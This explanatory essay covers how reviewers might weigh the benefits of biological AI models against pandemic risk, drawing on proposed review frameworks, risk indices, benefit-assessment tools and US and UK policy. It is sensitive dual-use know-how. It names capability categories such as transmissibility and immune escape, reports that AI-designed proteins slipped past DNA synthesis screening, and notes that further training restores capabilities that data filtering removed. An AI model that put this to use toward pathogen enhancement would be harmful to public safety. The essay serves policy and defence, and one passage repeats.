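# Weighing the benefits of biological AI models against pandemic risk

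## What a reviewer of a biological AI model has to decide

Biological AI models are machine-learning systems trained on substantial amounts of biological data, such as genetic sequences or protein structures, rather than mainly on text. Some predict how a mutation will affect a protein, and others generate new sequences, including working proteins that do not exist in nature. Biologists use them to replace some laboratory trial and error with computer predictions, which could speed up work on medicines, crops and environmental clean-up. A few could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, in the worst case one that can cause a pandemic. In 2025 and 2026, scientists and funders proposed that reviewers assess a model's risks and benefits before anyone builds it, then combine the two into one assessment, but they mostly did not specify how to combine them.

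### One model, two uses

The risk and the benefit often come from the same ability. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from influenza. A model that designs antibodies to bind to a protein on the surface of the flu virus could help to make a treatment. But the model learns in training how proteins bind to each other in general, and nothing inside it separates one use of that knowledge from another, so a malicious user could apply it to how a virus's surface protein binds to the cells the virus infects.

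Most biological AI models pose no substantial risk, and a prediction is some way from a working pathogen. Hanke and colleagues describe research in which AI-designed variants of proteins got past the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Developers could patch the software, and the variants were not active enough in laboratory tests. Those findings are mildly reassuring, but Hanke and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 1,100 biological AI models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse.

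### The proposed review

Hanke and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University call for a risk-benefit review before training starts, a structured assessment of a model's likely harms and gains and the safeguards it needs. They want the review this early partly because many developers publish their model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model, and nobody can recall weights once they are out. Some safeguards also only work if developers build them in from the start. And developers of biological models, unlike those of general chatbots, usually know what they are making. The team behind EVEScape, for instance, set out to predict which viral mutations escape the immune system, which is useful to both vaccine designers and anyone trying to defeat a vaccine.

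A model gets a review if it meets either of two triggers. The first is a reasonable expectation that the model will have a capability of concern, meaning one that could help make a pathogen more dangerous, for example by raising its transmissibility, or defeat existing protections such as the screening of DNA orders. The second is the use of any training data at Biosecurity Data Level 1 or above. Hanke and a wider group of researchers proposed these levels in other papers, and they sort datasets from 0 to 4 by how much they could contribute to dangerous capabilities. The data trigger leaves less to the developer's judgment and also covers broad foundation models, whose eventual abilities are hard to foresee. Expected benefits don't trigger a review, because Hanke and colleagues assume by default that building these models is good.

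At a university, the lead scientist would flag the model, and a funder could also catch it when reading the grant application. A company would rely on its own ethics board. All of this would be voluntary at first. The authors admit that a scientist who expects a review to take time or money may not flag anything.

In the risk review that follows, the score should go up with the number of capabilities of concern, how severe they are, how many pathogens they extend to and how likely the model is to have them. It should also go up with the level, amount and quality of the sensitive data, and again if nobody outside the team has that data, since then no existing model is likely to match the new one. Reviewers also ask whether the model would go beyond what open models can already do, and how easily someone could retrain it for harm. The authors point to existing rubrics for scoring severity,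 including the Global Risk Index from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, but don't provide their own.

Two more factors on the list, how openly the developers plan to release the model and which safeguards they plan to use, are decisions rather than properties of the model. The review is meant to influence these decisions. A risk score therefore applies to a model together with its release plan, and someone has to score it again when the plan changes.

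Benefit assessment is underdeveloped across the life sciences, according to Hanke and colleagues, and no scheme exists for biological AI models, though they think reviewers could adapt a RAND tool designed for laboratory research. Developers should describe a near-term public health use, how the model would lead to it, how long that would take and the conditions under which it is plausible. Reviewers should also consider whether another approach would bring comparable benefits without similar capabilities of concern. This question is worth asking, but it brings some of the risk into the benefit score. A model can score low on benefit because a safer alternative exists, and a reviewer who then also marks it down for risk may be counting the same risk twice.

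### The missing step

After the two reviews, the reviewer has to combine their results. Hanke and colleagues want this done with a composite score, a single number or grade made from several separate scores, which they call "the bottom-line assessment". They give this step five sentences. In the first two, they call for the score and add that it should include qualitative considerations as well as numbers. The other three are about mitigation, which they say should "tip the balance" of a risky model towards benefit.

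The proposal gives no further guidance on how to combine the scores. It doesn't specify whether to subtract risk from benefit, divide one by the other or put both on a grid. Nor does it specify how much benefit makes up for a given risk, or whether some risks are too high for any benefit to make up for. The authors write that their framework "does not pose a quantifiable risk–benefit scoring system", and they leave quantitative scores and decision thresholds to later research and expert working groups. That is reasonable for a first proposal in a young field, but the framework asks for a bottom line with a quantitative component and gives no way to compute one, so anyone who runs such a review today has to devise their own method for step four.

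To keep reviewers consistent, the authors suggest training, worked examples to anchor the criteria, at least two independent reviewers per case, and an anonymized registry of past decisions. I expect these to help with the scores that go into the combining rule. They do much less for the rule itself, because two reviewers can agree perfectly on a composite score that a bad rule produced.

These should help with the individual scores but much less with the rule for combining them, because two reviewers can agree on a composite score even when the rule that produced it is bad.

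Rubrics like the Global Risk Index, whose levels run from "very low" to "critical", produce ordinal scores. These give only an order, so a 4 is higher than a 2 but not necessarily twice as high. Arithmetic on such scores needs a justification, and the proposal does not include one.

### The options on the table

A score is useful only if it helps someone choose, and the choice is rarely just yes or no. For example, developers might want to train a vaccine-design model on sensitive viral data and then publish it in full. Scores of 4 for risk and 4 for benefit would not help a funder decide what to do. The funder needs to know how much each alternative, such as leaving out the sensitive data or restricting access to the model, would reduce both the risk and the benefit.

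Open release preserves the most benefit, at least in the short run, because any laboratory can use the model and build on it. But the developer gives up all control. Users can remove safeguards or fine-tune the model (train it further) on any data, and no one can monitor what they do.

Data filtering means leaving sensitive pathogen data out of a model's training data. It costs little, but developers have to do it before training. The developers of ESM3-open, Evo 1 and Evo 2, three well-known models of proteins and genomes, left out some viral sequences. According to Hanke and colleagues, this made the models worse at tasks relevant to misuse while preserving their overall function. However, someone with the weights and the missing data can restore much of the lost ability. A model that is bad at viruses is also less useful to vaccine researchers, so filtering might remove most of the benefit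 of the model in the example.

Under managed access, only vetted users can work with a model, usually through a controlled service. The host can then watch for suspicious use, keep the other safeguards in place, and require stricter checks as the potential for misuse rises. Running such a service takes money that academic groups often lack, and a user may still leak code or data. Experts disagree about how well this would work. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said of tiered access, "Once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control." Jennifer Gibson of the data repository Dryad thought the technical side could be fairly easy and the harder question was who should be responsible for it.

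The last option is not to build the model. Hanke and colleagues reserve this for a model that would greatly enable misuse, would bring few benefits and has no adequate mitigation. All three conditions have to hold, so the advice is safe but not very helpful, because hardly anyone would fund such a model. The difficult case is a model with a high risk, a large benefit and no adequate mitigation, where the reviewer has to weigh the risk against the benefit.

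Developers can also combine these options or postpone part of the decision. A reviewer might approve training on the condition that the developers offer the model only through managed access if later tests show it performs well on viruses outside its training data. This is useful when a reviewer has to judge a model before it exists. Refusing or delaying approval also has drawbacks. Hanke and colleagues warn that slow or inconsistent mandatory reviews could push developers towards places with weaker oversight, which might raise the total risk.

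### The rules in December 2026

When Hanke and colleagues published their proposal in June 2026, they knew of no legally binding requirement anywhere to reduce the misuse risks of biological AI models. The main US policy at the time dated from 2024 and covered research on dual-use agents and enhanced pandemic pathogens. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) explains that the policy applied only to government-funded research and required that the benefits of work on enhanced pathogens justify the pandemic risk. The policy only recommended that institutions voluntarily review computer models that directly enable the design of such a pathogen. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to revise or replace the policy.

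The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which is roughly work that makes a biological agent more dangerous and could seriously harm society. Research that might fall under that definition can go ahead only after an independent board has reviewed it.

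The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even where scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as an institution in a listed country. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent that came out of the computer work, so training the model is mostly outside the policy. The new text does not include the 2024 recommendation of a voluntary review for computer models. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House science office will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology.

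Even for laboratory work, the policy gives little guidance on how to weigh benefits against risks. Scientists and their institutions must submit a full risk-benefit assessment, but the guidance on method is little more than a footnote stating that reviewers should weigh the benefit of medical countermeasures against the possible harm to society. The new board has to write its own criteria, so it may yet provide a method. Some microbiologists think the government has already got the balance wrong. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

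The policy is also not fully in operation. Funding agencies had 120 days, until mid-November, to issue guidance to institutions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the largest US funder of medical research, kept projects already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency set its own requirements. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still listed that pause as in place.

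UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, issued a statement in 2025 that lists AI among the technologies that could be misused in pathogen research. The funder relies on self-governance, backed by funding conditions, and encourages researchers to seek independent advice so that the expected benefits "significantly outweigh the risks". This test is stricter than the American one of 2024, which required the benefits to justify the risk. Neither funder quantified its standard, so it is impossible to tell how much stricter the British one is.

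The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, runs the International Bio Funders' Compact for private funders. Members commit to reviewing the safety and security of projects before funding them. For research that could cause widespread harm, NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks*, published in 2026, sets four requirements: safe and responsible conduct, measures to minimize the remaining risk, substantial near-term public health benefits with a plausible plan to share them fairly, and proof that no safer research could achieve the same ends. Funders should also ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks when compared with spending the same money on something safer. The guidance does not yet cover AI models, though this comparison would suit them well. The first screening question is whether the project is entirely computational. If it is, NTI refers the funder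 to existing guidelines while it works on a separate framework.

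## Scoring the risk

A reviewer can base a risk score on three published resources: a list of capabilities to look for, an index that grades existing biological AI models, and a tool that weighs the severity of a change to a pathogen against the skill needed to make it. All three assess what a model could help someone do. They don't estimate how likely an attack is or how many people it would kill, and comparing the risk with the benefits eventually requires both estimates.

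### Capabilities of concern

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) takes thirteen categories of worrying research from the 2024 US pathogen policy and gives examples of what an AI model might do in each. Nine apply to pathogens and toxins in general: how easily an agent spreads, how ill it makes its host, how toxic it is, how well it survives and disperses in the environment, which hosts it can infect, whether tests detect it, whether treatments work on it, whether existing immunity stops it, and how susceptible a population is to it. The other four concern pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Three repeat earlier categories for humans specifically (spread, severity and immune escape), and the fourth covers making or obtaining such a pathogen.

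Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to test for the pandemic categories first. A toxin, or a pathogen that doesn't spread between people, can kill many, but the harm is self-limiting, while a transmissible pathogen keeps spreading. They acknowledge that ordinary biosafety practice gives more attention to smaller, more common accidents. They also advise against working from a list of named pathogens because such a list, though easy to follow, misses anything new and can give false reassurance.

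The categories make a good checklist, but counting ticks is a poor way to score risk. For example, a model that predicts how well a virus spreads among humans gets a tick in both groups for that one ability. Pannu and colleagues also expect progress across capabilities to be somewhat correlated. Hanke and colleagues want the risk score to rise with the number of capabilities, so a reviewer using their approach should first merge ticks that reflect the same ability.

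A tick also doesn't show how good the model is at the task. When the list came out in May 2025, scientists had fully realized and validated only one of its examples, which concerned immune escape. Ability is hard to measure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) warns that a model can do well on some benchmarks by picking up simple statistical features, such as sequence length, without capturing much of the biology. The surest test of a generated sequence is to make it in a laboratory, which creates a risk of accidents. According to Pannu and colleagues, this is why the US government asked researchers to develop harmless proxy tests.

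Pannu and colleagues would tie the test results to thresholds set in advance. Each threshold specifies how large an increase in capability is unacceptable and what action to take once a model crosses it. Lee (2026), in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, takes a similar "if-then" approach and matches hazardous capabilities to policy responses. Setting thresholds early makes it harder to move them later for a promising model. But someone still has to decide where to set them, and that depends on how much harm the capability would probably cause, which a capability test can't measure.

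### The Global Risk Index

In 2025, Webster and colleagues at RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index, which grades real tools rather than listing capabilities in the abstract. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the team chose them. The team defined eight categories, including protein engineering, viral vector design, vaccine design and experiment automation. It found 890 tools through a literature search, another 196 through expert suggestions and 45 more through a targeted search, for a total of 1,131. (Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107.) The team narrowed these to 367 that might have frontier capabilities, and then to 57 that covered a range of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities.

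The team assessed each of the 57 tools on two criteria. Misuse-relevant capability measures how much a tool's functions could help someone cause harm. Maturity and availability measures how well developed the tool is and how easily people can get it. The team then combined them into a composite score with three bands. It rated 13 tools (23%) red, the band for which it recommends action. It rated another 15 (26%) amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

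These percentages describe only the 57 graded tools, not biological AI in general. The team selected advanced tools, chose them for variety, and did not grade the other 1,074. The 13 red tools are about 1% of all 1,131, so at least that share of the whole collection is red, but the full share is unknown.

Eight of the 13 red tools were fully open source, and Chan and colleagues report no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. Developers apparently weren't withholding the more worrying tools. A reviewer therefore can't use one criterion as a proxy for the other. Two tools may share a band for different reasons and need different remedies, because restricting access makes a tool less available but no less capable. Recording both assessments next to the band helps show which remedy fits.

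The index needs some adapting for reviews that take place before training, because it grades existing tools. A proposed model has no maturity yet, and its availability is only planned. If reviewers graded every proposal as immature because nobody had built it, every proposal would look safer than it is. They should instead grade the model as it will be if the project succeeds and the developers release it as planned.

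Outside reviewers also can't use the grade of the closest existing tool as a reference point. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, point out that the index doesn't name its 57 finalists, and they take this to be a deliberate choice to avoid helping anyone misuse the tools, which is a sensible precaution. They add that protein engineering had the most tools in need of immediate action, which gives reviewers a reason to look harder at proposals in that field.

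Zakaria presents the index as an aid to choosing which tools deserve deeper assessment, recommends urgent testing of the priority tools, and lists cost-benefit analysis and threat modelling among the improvements for future assessments. A red band is a good reason to look closely at a model, but it doesn't show that the model does more harm than good.

RAND is building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, partly because a one-off index soon goes out of date. Most of the 57 finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research. The observatory will assess new tools as they emerge. RAND eventually wants to find them with automated web searches and screen them with a specialized language model before experts assess them. RAND will publish summaries and reserve the detailed assessments for trusted government users.

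The most useful part of the observatory for a pre-training review may be a planned calculator for developers. They will enter their model's characteristics and their deployment choices, and get back a risk self-assessment and pointers to voluntary safeguards. RAND states that the result will not work as a safety certificate. That caution is justified because developers have an interest in a low score. A reviewer could run the same calculator independently and ask about any answers that differ.

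### Severity and skill

A model that could help cause serious harm is less worrying if hardly anyone has the skill to use it. Researchers at RAND have developed a risk-scoring tool that takes this into account. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool as combining two components. One covers the biological modification, with risk factors such as a changed host range, immune evasion and greater transmissibility. The other covers the capacity of the person or group who would attempt the modification.

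Both components matter, so a reviewer should show each one alongside the combined score. One model could help a few dozen leading virologists make something extremely dangerous, while another could help thousands of students make something moderately dangerous. The two models might get the same combined score, but a check on users' credentials would keep out most of the students and almost none of the virologists. Chan and colleagues make the related point that insiders can get around verification and monitoring, which makes safeguards on the model less effective.

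More people can misuse a model that takes little skill to use, but the most capable users may still account for much of the danger. Chan and colleagues note that states and similarly equipped groups may gain less from AI in relative terms because they can already do so much. Even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms for groups with specialist staff, private data and advanced laboratories. A single grade for "skill needed" would miss this difference between users. Chan and colleagues recommend assessing different groups of users separately.

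Skill at a computer also differs from skill in a laboratory. The best evidence comes from studies of chatbots rather than biological AI models. In a randomized trial with 153 participants, described by both Chan and colleagues and Marshall and colleagues, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to virology. However, the trial had limited power to detect a difference because so many people in both groups failed to finish the whole workflow, and there were signs of progress on some individual steps. By contrast, in a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI help were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

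Biological AI models mostly make the computer work easier. Someone who wants to misuse one still has to turn a prediction into a living pathogen. That may be the hardest part of the project, and a model that removes all the difficulty from design may not help with it. A reviewer should therefore score digital skill and laboratory skill separately.

The digital grade will also go out of date quickly. Many biological models are awkward to install and run, which has kept people without training from using them. But general-purpose AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with other software, are starting to do this work for users. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that such agents can manage the initial interactions with biological tools, which could lower the expertise a user needs. Chan and colleagues cite work in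 which Claude, Anthropic's language model, independently designed new proteins that bound their targets in laboratory tests.

Nobody knows yet how much this changes the overall risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there is little research on how much more accessible chat interfaces make these tools, or on whether novices or experts gain more. Until there is more, it would be unwise to give a model a low risk score mainly because it is hard to use.

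### Adjusting the score for a particular model

A reviewer can take a starting grade from the published scores and should then adjust it for what the proposed model adds to existing tools, how open it will be and what data its developers will train it on.

A model adds little risk if anyone can already download another that does the same thing equally well. The National Academies call the difference that AI makes "capability uplift". *From capability uplift to capability governance* (Luhachack, Connell and Berger, 2026) describes it as a way to assess how AI-enabled tools increase or change biosecurity risks. To apply it, the reviewer identifies the best tool a malicious user could get today, compares its performance on the worrying task with the new model's expected performance, and scores the gap. The comparison should include ordinary methods as well as AI, and Pannu and colleagues mention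 search engines as one such baseline.

This adjustment can miss risk that builds up over a series of models. Suppose ten teams each propose a model slightly better than the last. Each model adds little to what is already available, so it gets a low score, but together the ten add a great deal. One remedy is to compare every model with a baseline from a fixed date as well as with the current best model. The first comparison shows how far the field has moved since that date, and the second shows how much refusing this particular model would achieve.

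Openness affects both who can use the model and for how long. Chan and colleagues call access control the most consequential safeguard, since the others lapse once the weights are public. With open release, the reviewer also has to consider risks after the launch date. In five years, people will be able to combine the published weights with better agents and more automated laboratories, so a model that is hard to misuse in 2026 may become easier to misuse even if nobody changes it.

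The Global Risk Index already includes availability in its composite score, so a reviewer who raises that score for an open release would count availability twice. It is cleaner to start from the capability assessment alone and then factor in the release plan.

Training data matter mainly as evidence of what a model will be able to do. Before training, there is no model to test, so the level and amount of sensitive data are among the best clues available. After training, test results on the worrying tasks are better evidence, and they should largely replace the data score rather than add to it.

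Leaving out sensitive data should lower the score by less than it might seem. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained Evo 2 further on the kind of viral data its developers had left out. The model gained a modest ability to identify variants of the virus behind COVID-19 that escape immunity. Testers also got ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins in a large fraction of attempts, even though its data had been filtered. Filtering still has some value as an obstacle, since Evo 2's gain was modest, but it is weak evidence that a capability is gone.

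Openness and data therefore have to go into the score together. For the vaccine-design model from the previous section, the reviewer would be grading something different under each plan:

| Plan | Capability to grade | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Open release, sensitive data included | Everything the model can do, and anything further training could add | Anyone, permanently |
| Open release, sensitive data left out | What the model can do after a user tries to restore the missing ability | Anyone for the basic model; people with the data and some skill for the restored one |
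| Managed access, sensitive data included | Everything the service allows, with some allowance for leaks | Vetted users, and anyone who steals the weights |
| Managed access, sensitive data left out | What the filtered model can do within the service | Vetted users, with less to gain from a theft |

Four scores take longer to produce than one, but they let the funder see how much risk each safeguard removes.

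Chan and colleagues have their own risk tiers, which also change with context. They place protein design on its own in the moderate tier, and raise it to a higher tier when the user can also order synthetic DNA, works inside a trusted institution or has automated equipment to run the experiments. They describe the tiers as a heuristic for coordinating governance rather than a validated scoring system. Any grade a reviewer reaches through the adjustments above would also be better treated as a heuristic.

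### Probability and deaths

A capability grade covers only part of the path to a catastrophe. Someone has to want to cause mass harm, obtain the model, get a useful result from it, make the pathogen and release it, and the pathogen then has to spread. A high grade means the model could make one or two of these steps easier. It doesn't show how likely the others are, so the whole sequence could be very unlikely even for a tool graded red.

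Experts disagree about how much weight to give a capability on its own. *Virologist Opinions* warns that relying only on the theoretical potential for misuse may overestimate the risk, and that badly designed rules could hold back useful work without making anyone much safer. Chan and colleagues know of no published study that takes an AI-designed new human pathogen from design to experimental validation, but they think the barriers between a design and a physical pathogen are falling. The lack of a demonstration is also weaker evidence than it would be in most fields, since few responsible scientists would attempt one.

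Severity grades don't measure how many people would die. An outbreak that kills five thousand people and a pandemic that kills fifty million differ by a factor of ten thousand, yet both could easily get the top grade on a scale from "very low" to "critical". Because the grades are ordinal, a reviewer can't recover that difference by multiplying them. The number of deaths also depends on things outside the model, such as how quickly health authorities notice the outbreak and whether a vaccine exists.

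At least one score is meant to estimate casualties, though it is for publicly accessible language models rather than biological ones. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) divides an attack by a non-state group into four stages: research, procurement, building and deployment. The main score is meant to approximate the expected number of casualties per incident, and a cumulative version the total over many incidents. These units are much closer to what a comparison with benefits needs. But casualties per incident don't account for how often incidents happen, so a reviewer who wants the total also needs an estimate of their frequency.

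Most reviewers of a biological AI model won't have such a figure. They can still write down the scenario behind their grade: who would misuse the model, which step it would make easier, what that person could do without it, and roughly how large the outbreak would be. Two reviewers who both chose "high" may find that one was thinking of a local outbreak and the other of a pandemic. Anyone who later tries to estimate a probability and a death toll will also have a specific scenario to work from.

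## Scoring the benefit

Reviewers have fewer tools for scoring the benefit of a biological AI model than for scoring its risk. No one has made a scheme for scoring the benefit of these models, so reviewers have to borrow from laboratory research on pathogens, where scientists and funders have argued about the value of dangerous experiments for more than a decade.

### Why benefit lags behind risk

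Benefits are hard to predict. *A Simple Benefit Assessment Framework to Support Decisions on Human Pathogen Research* (Greene and Casagrande, 2022) points out that the public health benefits of pathogen research usually take a long time to arrive, reach some parts of the world and not others, and depend on technical details that experts dispute. Claims about them therefore tend to be vague. Experts mostly defend a project with a qualitative argument, which outsiders can't easily check, rather than an estimate of lives saved.

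Institutions also pay more attention to harm than to benefit. For *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) adapted a 2014 US government assessment guide, partly because it had detailed questions about both risks and benefits. Other forms either concentrated on risks or assessed whole technologies rather than single projects. Hanke and colleagues go further and write that laboratory frameworks assume less risk means more benefit, giving NTI's guidance for funders as their example.

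A good peer review isn't enough to establish a project's public health benefit. Greene and Casagrande separate that benefit from scientific merit, which covers the knowledge a project would add and its chance of success. A model can be excellent science and still have no plausible route to a medicine. The people who know most about a project's benefits are usually the ones asking for funding, so reviewers need a way to test their claims.

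### Factors and indicators

Williams, Tarangelo and colleagues at RAND (2025) proposed a tool for assessing laboratory research, which Hanke and colleagues summarize as a set of benefit factors, each with concrete indicators. The factors include improvements to existing medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and similar protections), targets for new ones, better diagnostics, early warning or predictive modeling, and pathogen monitoring. For each factor a project affects, the reviewer considers how many products would reach the market, how soon the work would have an effect, how ready the technology is, and how much it improves on existing methods.

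For the vaccine-design model from the earlier sections, the reviewer would probably score two factors, existing countermeasures and new vaccine targets, and leave the rest blank. The indicators might then become these questions:

| Indicator | Question about the vaccine-design model | What could mislead the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Products to market | How many vaccines would reach patients because of the model? | A count of products ignores how many people each one protects |
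| Time to impact | When would the first people benefit? | The developers may leave out the years of trials and manufacturing |
| Technology readiness | How close is the technology to routine use? | The software can be ready long before any vaccine is |
| Improvement over existing methods | How much better or faster is this than current vaccine design? | The answer depends on which current method the developers choose |

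Technology readiness levels, a standard engineering scale, run from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system that works in everyday use. A technology at level 2 will nearly always take longer to have an effect than one at level 8, so a reviewer who adds the readiness score to the time score penalizes the same delay twice. Readiness is more useful as a check on the developers' timeline. If they promise a vaccine in three years from a method at level 2, they should explain how they will meet that date.

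Broad models cause a different problem, because a general protein model could plausibly help with every factor on the list, and many weak claims might outscore one strong claim. Hanke and colleagues want developers to specify a primary benefit pathway, which limits this problem. They also expect some benefit findings to apply to whole categories of models, so reviewers wouldn't have to assess each model from scratch.

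### The disease as an upper limit

Greene and Casagrande ask how much a project could achieve at most, rather than predicting what it will achieve. If research on H5N1 bird flu is meant to protect people from H5N1, its benefit can't exceed the harm H5N1 would otherwise do. The reviewer assumes the research works perfectly and protects everyone. This avoids arguments about whether the research will succeed and whether poor countries will get a resulting vaccine.

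If the upper limit on a project's benefit is lower than its risk, a reviewer can conclude that the project isn't worthwhile. Greene and Casagrande cite Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who argued that the plausible risks of trying to predict which animal viruses will jump to humans outweigh even the benefit of preventing every such jump. When the limit is higher than the risk, the reviewer learns only that the project might be worthwhile.

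The framework itself consists of six yes-or-no questions, which Greene and Casagrande arrange and repeat along the branches of a flowchart. A reviewer who isn't a specialist can answer them from the proposal, without guessing the results. They draw on three ideas:

- **Whether the pathogen is around.** Benefits are greater if any variant circulates in people or domestic animals, has done so, or soon will.
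- **Whether the exact variants under study are around.** Research on a form that nature is unlikely to produce has less certain benefits.
- **Whether the work is for a countermeasure.** A project may study one pathogen to treat a different disease, or modify a pathogen to make a vaccine from it, and it should get credit for that.

The answers place the research at one of five levels, from "Extremely uncertain benefits" to "More certain benefits". Research on a stand-in virus gets the level of the disease it is meant to help with. Work on a cat virus used as a model for HIV therefore scores high, while work on a stand-in for smallpox scores low because smallpox no longer circulates.

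These levels rank benefits but don't measure their size. The questions are mainly about circulation, so a virus that causes mild colds could get the same level as one that kills thousands of people a year. The chart also partly reflects risk. Greene and Casagrande note that a pathogen that isn't circulating poses a greater accident risk, because a leak would release something new. A low benefit level and a high risk score may therefore reflect the same fact. The framework is also untested. A note published with the white paper describes the project as unfinished and in need of funding, and the authors wanted a workshop to try the questions on sample proposals.

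The method is awkward to apply to AI because its questions are about the specific variants that a project will study or create. Nobody can list in advance all the variants that a sequence-generating model could produce. A bigger problem is that the upper limit is too high for general models. Suppose a protein-design model might help with 200 diseases. Its upper limit is the combined harm of all 200, and almost any risk looks small next to that. To get a useful figure, the reviewer has to estimate what share of the harm the model would prevent, which is the judgment the limit was supposed to avoid.

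The limit becomes useful again if the reviewer applies it only to the disputed part of the model. For a general model, the dispute is usually about whether to include sensitive viral data. The model would help with cancer or diabetes either way, so the benefit at stake is roughly what the viral data adds, and the harm done by the relevant viral diseases limits that benefit. This is approximate, because scientists also use harmless viruses to deliver gene therapies, and data on one group of viruses may improve predictions about another.

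The limit falls further if the model only speeds up work that someone would eventually have done anyway. Suppose a disease will kill 2,000 people a year until a vaccine arrives. Over ten years, the upper limit is 20,000 deaths prevented. But if the model only brings the vaccine forward by a year, it can prevent at most 2,000. Developers often describe the benefit of AI as faster research, so the smaller figure is usually the right one.

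### What a safer route would achieve

A large benefit doesn't justify a risk if a safer project would bring the same benefit. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, applied this argument to experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. They started from the Nuremberg Code, a set of research ethics principles written after the Second World War, which requires that an experiment's results be "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". A reviewer should therefore assess an experiment's marginal benefit, which is the public health benefit it offers beyond what the same resources would bring if spent on something else.

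Lipsitch and Galvani thought the benefit of risky experiments on influenza was small. They listed safer approaches, such as studying single viral proteins, using viruses that can't replicate, comparing the sequences of human and bird viruses, and developing vaccines that work against many strains. They argued that these approaches would also be more informative, because the effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the virus's genes. For example, changes that altered the behavior of one H5N1 strain failed to do so in more recent ones.

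They also doubted that anyone could use the results. Advocates hoped that knowing the dangerous mutations would help health authorities spot a threatening virus in nature. But between 2008 and 2013, countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of highly pathogenic bird flu, while the main US sequence database received only about 1,400 H5N1 sequences, most of them over eight months old when they became public. An AI model that predicts dangerous mutations depends on the same surveillance, so its developers should be able to explain who would act on a prediction and how quickly.

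Other microbiologists hold that safer methods can't provide some knowledge. Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale (2023), in *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments*, argue that scientists can't predict how well a virus will transmit from its genes or from cell cultures. They have to observe transmission in an outbreak or test it in an experiment, and if the virus has never spread among people, only an experiment is possible. In their view, the ferret experiments proved that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, which made preparing for it more urgent. They accept that each experiment needs a risk-benefit calculation, but want it to include the risk of remaining ignorant.

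The two sides are partly answering different questions. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, criticizes a US rule that allowed a risky experiment only if no safer method could "address the same question". Almost any change of method changes the question slightly, so the rule excludes hardly anything. Evans would instead ask whether another project could achieve the same goal, such as a better vaccine. He cites an analysis by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that found gain-of-function work uniquely useful for 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals in influenza and 3 of 13 in coronaviruses. Casadevall and colleagues are therefore right that gain-of-function work has no substitute for some goals, but it does for most of the goals on Gryphon's list.

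Reviewers of AI models should also ask what purpose a model's predictions would serve. A model may be the only one that predicts a particular property of a virus, but that can still be a weak argument for its benefit, because vaccine developers might not need the prediction.

Lipsitch and Galvani's paper described sequence analysis and molecular modeling as "intrinsically safe" and recommended them as alternatives to dangerous laboratory work. A reviewer of a biological AI model is now assessing the risks of that kind of computer work, but the model may still be safer than the experiments it replaces. Hanke and colleagues note that models can increasingly predict which hosts a virus infects and what its mutations do, which once took experiments on animals. If laboratories will do fewer of those experiments because of the model, the accidents they avoid are part of its benefit, but any extra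 accidents from experiments done to check its predictions count as a risk.

Once the reviewer has chosen an alternative, the marginal benefit is simple to calculate. If the vaccine-design model would bring a vaccine forward by twelve months with the sensitive viral data and by nine months without it, the marginal benefit of the data is three months. The risk score should use the same comparison. A reviewer who scores risk as the increase over what existing models can do, but scores benefit as everything the new model can do, will approve too much.

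### Farms and the environment

The factors that Hanke and colleagues list from RAND's tool all concern infectious disease or medicine. Greene and Casagrande's framework covers only diseases of people and domestic animals. Biological AI models also have uses that would fall outside both.

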